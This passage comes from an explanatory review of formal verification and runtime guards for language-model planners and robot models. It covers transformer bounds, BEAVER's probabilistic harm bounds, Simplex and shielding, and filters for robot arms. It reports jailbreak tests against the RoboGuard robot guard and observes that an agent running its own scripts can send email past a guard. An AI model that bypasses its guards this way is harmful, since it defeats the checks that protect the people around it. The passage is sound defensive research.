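The results with random names show that the distribution can matter. Renaming everything in a planning problem doesn't change the problem, and it didn't affect the conventional planners, but GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks. Corrêa and colleagues point out that planning with language models is neither sound nor complete. A model can return an invalid plan, and its failure to find a plan does not show that none exists.

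A valid plan can still be dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on household and workplace tasks with hidden dangers. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or shutting it in a drawer would achieve the goal, but the drawer is safer. The models received the available actions, the goal and a description of the situation, but had to work out the dangers themselves.

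Among the models tested, better planning did not ensure safety. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, yet almost one in five of its valid plans was dangerous. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of valid plans by about 27 percentage points but raised the share of plans that avoided danger by less than five points.

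### Attention is hard to bound

Almost all current language models are transformers, which verifiers can handle only at very small sizes. The 2025 network verification competition included two vision transformers, with two and three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested has 671 billion parameters, roughly nine million times as many. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

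The number of parameters is only part of the explanation, since α,β-CROWN has verified properties of an image classifier with 138 million. Transformers also use an operation called attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. (In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of the image.) The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For one token's query, attention then computes

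score of token j: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d
weight of token j: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
output: a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

where d is the length of the query vector. The formula for the weights is called softmax. It turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Softmax is hard to bound tightly because every weight depends on every score. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10, and each score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The output is always exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, so a verifier that bounds the weights separately computes an output range of 2.4 to 17.6.

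*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact range of the output when the verifier knows only a range for each score. To find the lowest output, the method sorts the tokens by value, gives the tokens with the lowest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest scores, and tries every cutoff between the two groups. With n tokens, this takes n + 1 cases instead of 2ⁿ. The result is the tightest range possible from the score ranges alone, but it is still somewhat wider than the true range because real scores all depend on the same query and so don't vary independently.

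The scores themselves are also hard to bound. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, while attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. Suppose q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1. A standard upper bound on their product is the plane

qk ≤ q − k + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, this bound is 3, although the product is −1. The mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two:

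qk ≤ (1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1), for any α from 0 to 1

Their verifier adjusts α for each product by gradient descent, much as later versions of CROWN adjust the slopes of their lines. For six-layer classifiers, it sometimes proved robustness to changes 3.6 times as large as with an older method that always used the first plane, but it took around 85 times as long.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that the product, not softmax, makes attention hard to verify. If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, a computer can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei's method bounds the product and the softmax together, and halving the allowed change cuts its error to about a quarter.

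| Source | Network | What may change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaulen and colleagues | Image classifiers with 2 and 3 layers | Every pixel value, by 1/255 | The best tool settled 125 of 200 problems |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | Small attention model that tells 0 from 1 | Every pixel value, by 0.03 | Proved 78% of images robust (CROWN: 20%) |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | Similar model for all ten digits | Every pixel value, by 0.03 | Proved 1% of images robust (CROWN: 0.1%) |
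| Liu and colleagues | Review classifiers with up to 6 layers | The vector of one word | Found the largest provable change in 11 to 16 minutes on average for 6 layers |
| Ataei | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | The vectors that the head reads | Bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's |

The networks Liu and colleagues used are among the largest text transformers anyone has verified as a whole. They include TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, and all of them only classify reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, generates text, but Ataei bounded each of its 144 attention heads separately. A bound for the whole model would have to pass through 12 layers of heads and other operations, and it would become looser along the way.

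### Sentences with the same meaning form no simple region

A proof about a network needs a precisely described set of inputs. For a language model, an engineer might want the proof to cover every way of asking the rover to come home. That set includes "Return to base" and "Please bring the rover back now" but not "Do not return to base", which differs from the first request by only two words. No known formula specifies exactly which sentences belong in the set.

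Listing the sentences is also impractical. If each word in a 20-word request had five acceptable versions, the request could be written in 5²⁰ ways, about 95 trillion, without changing the word order.

Verifiers for text networks work with the vectors that represent words or sentences. Liu and colleagues allow one word's vector to move by a limited distance. Some synonyms may lie beyond that distance, and most points within it correspond to no word.

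The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, covers whole sentences. One of its two datasets concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns requests for medical advice. The designers built each problem as follows:

1. Take a sentence from the dataset, such as a question about whether the chatbot is a robot.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning by changing letters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
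3. Use another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a vector, which in this benchmark has 30 numbers.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Verify that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

This classifier has about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems. But the proofs don't cover Sentence-BERT, which produced the vectors. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the classifier could misclassify it. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the classifier's answer would be wrong even though the proof is correct.

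Robot models have the same problem with camera images, and replacing the camera with an image generator solves it only in part.

### "Cause no harm" has no formula

"Keep the two aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically" translates directly into an inequality between two altitudes, but there is no agreed way to formalize "Be helpful and cause no harm." People disagree about what counts as harm, and the answer often depends on facts that the system doesn't have. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and instead verifies language models against a fixed check, such as a search for certain strings or a classifier trained to recognize toxic text. A proof that a model passes such a check doesn't rule out harmful outputs that the check misses.

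Researchers can specify particular dangers. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, putting a knife on a table adds one to a danger counter if a child is near the table, and a plan is safe if the counter ends at zero. This makes the verdict exact and repeatable. The benchmark has 12,279 tasks, each with its own danger conditions. The hazards range from soaking a cleaning rag that then drips on a television to interrupting a church service to make a delivery. But a robot in people's homes would meet many situations for which nobody has written such conditions.

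Language models can also help write specifications. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to translate goals that video game testers wrote in everyday language. All six got more than 92% right, and the best got 96%. Some of the errors came from ambiguous wording. Such an error is easy to miss because every later step can be correct, as with the diver whose goal mentioned only the photograph.

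### Open-ended tasks have no complete model

A video game has exact rules because it is a program, yet Balyo and colleagues still attribute some failures to limits of the domain model. Corrêa and colleagues used tasks that came with complete PDDL models. A complete model for a household robot told to tidy the kitchen would have to include what happens when a wet bag tears, a pan is still hot or a cat runs past. A language model that answers email would need a model of the people who read its replies.

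Over-approximation can make up for missing detail about wheel slip, because an engineer can state a maximum, but it fails when nobody can say what the limits are. If the model allows any event in the kitchen, it includes disasters the robot can't prevent, so no proof succeeds, but if it excludes some events, the proof doesn't cover them.

The size of the network therefore matters less than the task. If a foundation model picks among four actions in the rover's 30-state model, the transition system is complete, and a tool could run the network in every reachable state, as some tools do with smaller learned policies. No complete transition system exists when the same foundation model works in a kitchen.

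### A proof about one response covers very little

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) arrange a model's possible responses in a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. They treat harm as the violation of a safety property, so once a partial response is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is therefore a lower bound on the probability of harm.

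To find such branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues identify a direction in the network's internal values that is associated with harmful responses, and use it to guide the search. Random sampling would often find nothing, because harmful responses from a well-trained model are rare. Steering affects only which branches are searched. The bound uses the model's ordinary probabilities, so it is valid even if the direction is badly chosen.

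A lower bound on harm can prove that a model is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built BEAVER, a tool that computes both lower and upper bounds by also tracking the probability it has not yet examined. Suppose a language model answers "drive" with a probability of 90% and "deploy" with a probability of 7%. If "drive" passes the check and "deploy" fails it, the probability of an acceptable answer is between 90% and 93%, because the unexamined answers account for the remaining 3%. BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished branch, and Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order reaches a given level of detail with fewer runs of the network.

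Both methods run the network instead of bounding it, so they work on much larger models than the attention verifiers do. BEAVER handled models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With the same budget, it proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a sampling-based method did.

Long responses remain difficult to verify. If the most probable token has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the most probable response has a total probability of 0.003%, and the verifier has to examine a huge number of others. The results also apply to only one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them by drawing prompts at random. For every model and task they tested, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their test distribution are risky. This statistical bound applies only to that distribution, and people who try to misuse a model don't choose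 their prompts from it.

If a deployed system uses tools, its prompt will include web pages, files and error messages that other people may have written. If it has a memory, notes from earlier sessions also affect its behavior. A proof would have to cover the model together with everything it reads and writes, much as a closed-loop proof covers a controller and its plant. Frequent updates to the weights would also require frequent new proofs.

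### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers think these obstacles can be overcome. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI's actions satisfy the specification in that model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, started a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop the idea.

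Critics mostly object to the world model. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this argument about biology, where the function of much of the RNA in the human body is unknown. It estimates that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this does not replace work on the safety of AI itself. It also argues that a plan to build only verified tools instead of general AI would lose out to competitors.

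Defenders accept many of the practical difficulties, but they expect AI to make formal methods take far less labor, and they consider strong guarantees more urgent as AI-assisted attackers become more capable. Reducing the labor would answer one complaint about formal methods, but it would not supply the missing rules of biology, so the critics have the better argument on that point.

ARIA's programme originally planned to fund a team that would train AI systems for this kind of work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped this plan because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis from May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to mathematical tools instead.

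The original programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a proof. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, focuses on tools that help AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. One early candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. A firewall has exact rules and runs on a computer, so it avoids most of the problems with specifications and world models. It is also close to the kind of project endorsed in the talk.

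### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now write proofs of major theorems, and because a computer checks these proofs, nobody has to trust the AI. This could remove much of the labor that has limited formal verification. To verify one SAT-based planner, people had to write a proof about 15 times as long as the program. If AI can do such work in hours, engineers could verify complete planners and executives and renew the proofs whenever the software changes.

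Unlike a famous theorem, "this robot will not hurt anyone" has no exact, agreed statement. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and check.

Some properties also cannot be proved because they are false. GPT-5 does produce dangerous plans, and the prompts that BEAVER proved risky do lead to bad responses. No prover can show that these models always behave safely until the developers change the models.

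Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some true properties almost certainly have only extremely long proofs, no matter who writes them. AI may still find better methods of bounding networks, or design networks that are easier to verify.

AI can also avoid the problem by writing a conventional planner or controller and a proof that it is correct. The guarantee then applies to the finished program, and the language model that wrote it needs none. Ammann describes a similar division of labor for neural controllers, in which AI does the hard work of finding a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, and a small trusted program checks it.

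## What can be guaranteed by checking what a foundation model proposes?

Engineers can guarantee that a machine never breaks a precisely stated safety rule, even if an unverified foundation model chooses its actions. They put a small program, called a runtime guard, between the model and the machine, and prove that the guard blocks every action that could lead to a violation. The proof assumes nothing about what the model proposes, so it holds for a model of any size.

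### The condition for a guarantee

The guard needs a set S of safe states. The rule holds in every state in S, and each of these states has a fallback, an available action whose possible outcomes all lie in S. The guard allows a proposed action if all its possible outcomes lie in S, and otherwise carries out the fallback. A machine that starts in S therefore stays in S, whatever the model proposes. S is an inductive invariant, like those PDR finds, but here the guard enforces it.

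The argument depends on four assumptions:

- The guard receives the machine's true state.
- Its predictions include everything that each action can lead to.
- Every action passes through the guard before it takes effect.
- The fallback works whenever the guard needs it.

Software agents can easily break the third assumption. If a language model is supposed to send email through a guarded function but can also run its own scripts, a script can send email without the guard.

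S is usually smaller than the set of states that currently obey the rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no action can prevent the crash, so the state is not in S.

A guard of this kind enforces only safety properties. It cannot ensure that "the rover eventually transmits its data", because no single step it could block violates that requirement. It could satisfy every rule about craters by keeping the rover parked forever.

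### From Simplex to shielding

Checking the output of an unverified component is a much older idea than foundation models. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the machine until a verified decision module switches control to a simple, verified backup. Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A small, verified program lets it rearrange the items but not change them, then checks in one pass that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct no matter what produced the first ordering, even if it was a person.

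A steering command has no such simple test of correctness, so Simplex checks whether the backup could still recover after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this. The engineer shrinks the set of recoverable states by the most the state can change between checks, and the guard switches to the backup when the state leaves the smaller set. A rover that drives at half a meter per second and checks ten times a second needs a margin of five centimeters.

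According to Sha, the Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its main control software is new and complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the limits of a secondary controller based on the well-understood control laws of the 747.

The unverified controller can also be a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system leveled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a system gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller. Both points matter for foundation models, which are huge and change often.

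The backup does not always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Shielding brought this idea to reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the guard automatically from a temporal-logic rule and an abstract model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks what happens and the system picks an action. S contains the states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

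In their example, a learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. When open, the valve adds one to two liters per second. Up to one liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow can add six liters, enough to fill the tank from 94. Within such limits, the learner can look for the setting that uses the least energy.

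Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if the abstract model allows a violation to follow. However, the system also wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes, so the proof gives no guarantee if a leak drains the tank faster than one liter per second.

### A guard for the rover's plan

Suppose a language model plans for the rover that travels between its base, the ridge and the study site. The guard enforces the antenna rule, which forbids a deployed antenna on the ridge, and the return rule, which requires that the rover always have a way back to base. S then contains 20 of the model's 30 states:

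- all ten states at base
- the four on the ridge with the antenna stowed and at least 1 unit of charge
- the six at the site with at least 2 units

The fallback is to stand still, which uses no charge in this model. The rover starts at base with 4 units of charge and the antenna stowed. An operator asks for two visits to the site, and the language model proposes five actions.

| Proposed action | State it would lead to | Guard's decision |
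|---|---|---|
| Drive to the ridge | Ridge, charge 3, stowed | Allow |
| Deploy the antenna | Ridge, charge 3, deployed | Block: breaks the antenna rule |
| Drive to the site | Site, charge 2, stowed | Allow |
| Drive to the ridge | Ridge, charge 1, stowed | Allow |
| Drive to the site | Site, charge 0, stowed | Block: no way back |

The last drive satisfies its precondition, so a validator that only replays the plan would accept it. The guard blocks it because S excludes states from which the rover cannot return home. The rover stays on the ridge with enough charge to return, but it has visited the site only once.

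The guard can make up for some errors in the domain model, because it reads the battery after every action. If the climb from base really uses two units of charge, the gauge shows 2 on the ridge instead of 3, and the guard blocks the first drive to the site. But if the gauge also reads one unit too high, the guard allows that drive, and the rover runs out of charge on the ridge on its way back.

However good the gauge is, the guard also misses dangers that neither its rules nor its 30 states include. For example, it would let the rover drive over a cable that engineers had laid across the ridge.

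### Sending the errors back to the language model

Blocking an action often leaves the task unfinished, so many systems check the whole plan before anything moves and ask the language model to correct it. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed such a system in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested it as follows:

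1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of programs, the critics, checks its format and then its constraints, such as whether the required flights exist.
3. If a critic finds an error, the system sends the error back with the original request, and the language model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only if all the critics approve. After ten rounds without approval, it gives up.

In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop of up to five rounds with the plan validator VAL.

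| Source | Model and task | Solved directly | Solved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundawar and colleagues | GPT-4o, trips through several cities | 3% | 40% |
| Gundawar and colleagues | GPT-4o, meeting times | 56% | 83% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, block stacking | 99% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, the same with meaningless names | 43% | 66% |

These models are old, and newer ones need less help. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the harder tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set. A validator would not have solved the rest, but it would have rejected every invalid plan among them. The critics guarantee that any plan the system returns is valid, but how often it returns one depends on the language model.

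The guarantee also depends on the critics being correct. Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so "correct" meant correct by the benchmark's rules. They also had GPT-4 Turbo write critics, which worked equally well after small repairs. An undetected bug in such a critic would void the guarantee.

If the requirement concerns the order of events, a model checker can take the validator's place, as PRISM does in VeriPlan.

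A checker can also provide feedback during training, but this guarantees nothing unless the checker also runs afterward. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, collected a language model's first invalid step on each of 60 training problems and added the corrected steps to its instructions. On a small grid with two rooms, 89% of its plans then stayed on the grid and out of the walls, compared with 59% for the best alternative. The system had no check to stop the other 11%, which were invalid.

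*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) used VAL's results as a reward for training a small language model. A plan earned 1 point if it reached the goal and lost 0.1 if an action's precondition failed. The model had already learned from examples to produce valid plans for about 80% of new problems in ten familiar domains, but for none in two unfamiliar ones. The reward made training faster, but the model still produced no valid plans in the unfamiliar domains.

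### Turning a rule into logic

A guard needs its rules in a formal language, but people state them in words. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) addresses this with an early guard for robots run by language models. The guard accepts constraints in everyday language and enforces them in temporal logic, building on methods for monitoring programs as they run. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, goes further and derives specific rules from general ones such as "do not harm humans".

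A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, reads the general rules and the robot's current map. It writes temporal-logic formulas about the places and objects on the map, for example that the robot must never go to a certain region. The guard turns the formulas into an automaton, a state machine that reads the proposed plan action by action and accepts it only if it satisfies the formulas. If the plan fails, the guard replaces it with one that satisfies them.

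The researchers tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They asked a simulated robot to do things like block an emergency exit or knock a shelf onto someone. The strongest attack prepared without access to the guard succeeded 92.3% of the time on the unguarded robot and 2.3% of the time on the guarded one. When attackers could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it, they succeeded 5.2% of the time. The guarded robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

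Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the guard always returns a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications", so the remaining failures come from missing or wrong formulas. For instance, the second model sometimes failed to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when this model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it did not. With no reasoning and more random sampling, 25.7% succeeded. These rates measure translation errors only indirectly, because a wrong formula that no attack exploits doesn't affect them. The tests used GPT-4o, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

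Even a tiny error in a formula can make a rule worthless. The correct form of the antenna rule is

G ¬(ridge ∧ deployed)

Swapping the first two symbols gives

¬G (ridge ∧ deployed)

which says only that the rover isn't on the ridge with its antenna deployed at every moment. Every run satisfies this, because the rover starts at base. Trying the formula on a run that is known to be dangerous would reveal the mistake.

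Automatic feedback helps less with errors of this kind. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses messages from a validator and a planner to repair planning models written by a language model. These messages can show that a planning model is malformed or has no plan, but a well-formed model with a wrong rule may produce no error message.

### Filters for robot motion

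A robot model that outputs motion has no plan to check, so the guard has to correct each command as it arrives. The toy rover, which must stay within a meter of its center line, already has a control envelope that a filter can enforce:

−2 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 2 − 2x

where x is the offset and u is the command. At an offset of 0.8 meters, the highest safe command is 0.4. If a robot model proposes 1, the filter sends 0.4 instead, and the rover stops at the edge of the corridor.

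If the camera reports 0.7 meters when the true offset is 0.8, the filter allows commands up to 0.6, and the rover ends up 1.1 meters from the line. An engineer who knows that the camera is never off by more than 0.1 meters can prevent this by allowing only commands that are safe for every offset from 0.6 to 0.8.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for robot arms called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position. AEGIS encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the arm's gripper in another. Twenty times a second, it replaces the proposed motion with the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition on the distance between the two ellipsoids. Each correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

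Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper never hits the object if the system identifies the object correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In simulation, though, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 17% to only 69%. Hu and colleagues mostly blame perception errors for the remaining collisions. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the forearm could knock over a glass that the gripper avoided.

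*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a tracker that follows moving objects. Across six kinds of motion, including no motion, the extended filter reduced collisions from 66% of runs to 27%, while AEGIS reduced them to 36%. On a physical arm, it reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3.

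Better cameras alone would not remove the remaining collisions. In one of the six conditions, the filter's collision rate was 22% with its cameras and 18% when the simulator supplied the object's exact shape and motion. Some of these collisions are harmless, because the benchmark counts any shift of the object by more than a millimeter as a collision, even if the robot never touches it. But the system breaks several assumptions of the proof. It holds each command for a twentieth of a second, only approximates how the arm's links move, and doesn't include the object's speed in its safety condition. When no command satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the robot model's original command, so it has no safe fallback. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

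Average results can also hide errors in what the filter protects. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model used the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object.

### When the guard stops the task

A filtered robot often avoids a collision but then fails to finish its task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary objects, the share of runs that were safe but unfinished rose from 1.5% to 22% with the filter. The filter did not lower the overall success rate, because many runs that had finished after a collision without it now finished with no collision.

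Hu and colleagues explain that one cause is the filter pushing the arm into positions that were rare in the robot model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaves erratically. The model also outputs commands in short batches and receives no information about a correction until the next batch.

An imprecise safe set can make a filter too strict. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a learned filter that keeps a robot from spilling the contents of a bag by preventing it from lifting the bag. The filter's training data labeled states only as safe or unsafe, so until the last moment the filter had little information about which actions were safer. The paper proposes training on a smoother measure of safety, so that the filter can make small corrections earlier.

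### Safety training and conformal prediction

Safety training changes the robot model itself. SafeVLA, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning to balance task success against the expected amount of unsafe behavior. Limiting that amount still permits violations. If the limit is one collision per hundred tasks, a robot that does a thousand tasks a day may average ten collisions a day.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by learning to estimate from camera images the set of states from which the robot can stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task inside this set and recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the method had 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. It has no proven shield, because neural networks produce both the set and the safety scores used to learn it. Such training can still make a guard more useful,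 since a model that rarely proposes dangerous actions needs fewer corrections.

Conformal prediction provides a statistical guarantee for a model of any size. Suppose engineers record the camera's largest error on each of n drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate δ, they take the error at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 drives and δ = 5%, this is the 95th error. If it is 0.1 meters, the camera's largest error on the next drive will be at most 0.1 meters with at least 95% probability. If the toy rover's filter uses 0.1 meters as its margin and its other assumptions hold, it keeps the rover in its corridor on at least 95% of drives.

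The calculation requires no knowledge of how the camera or its network works, but it assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that all possible orders of the 100 drives are equally likely. A dust storm on the next drive would break this assumption. The filter itself could also break it if engineers recorded the errors without the filter and its corrections lead the rover to places where the camera performs worse.

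The probability is also an average over drives, so the failure rate on one slope could be far above 5%. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate takes more recorded drives, at least 999 for a rate of one in a thousand.
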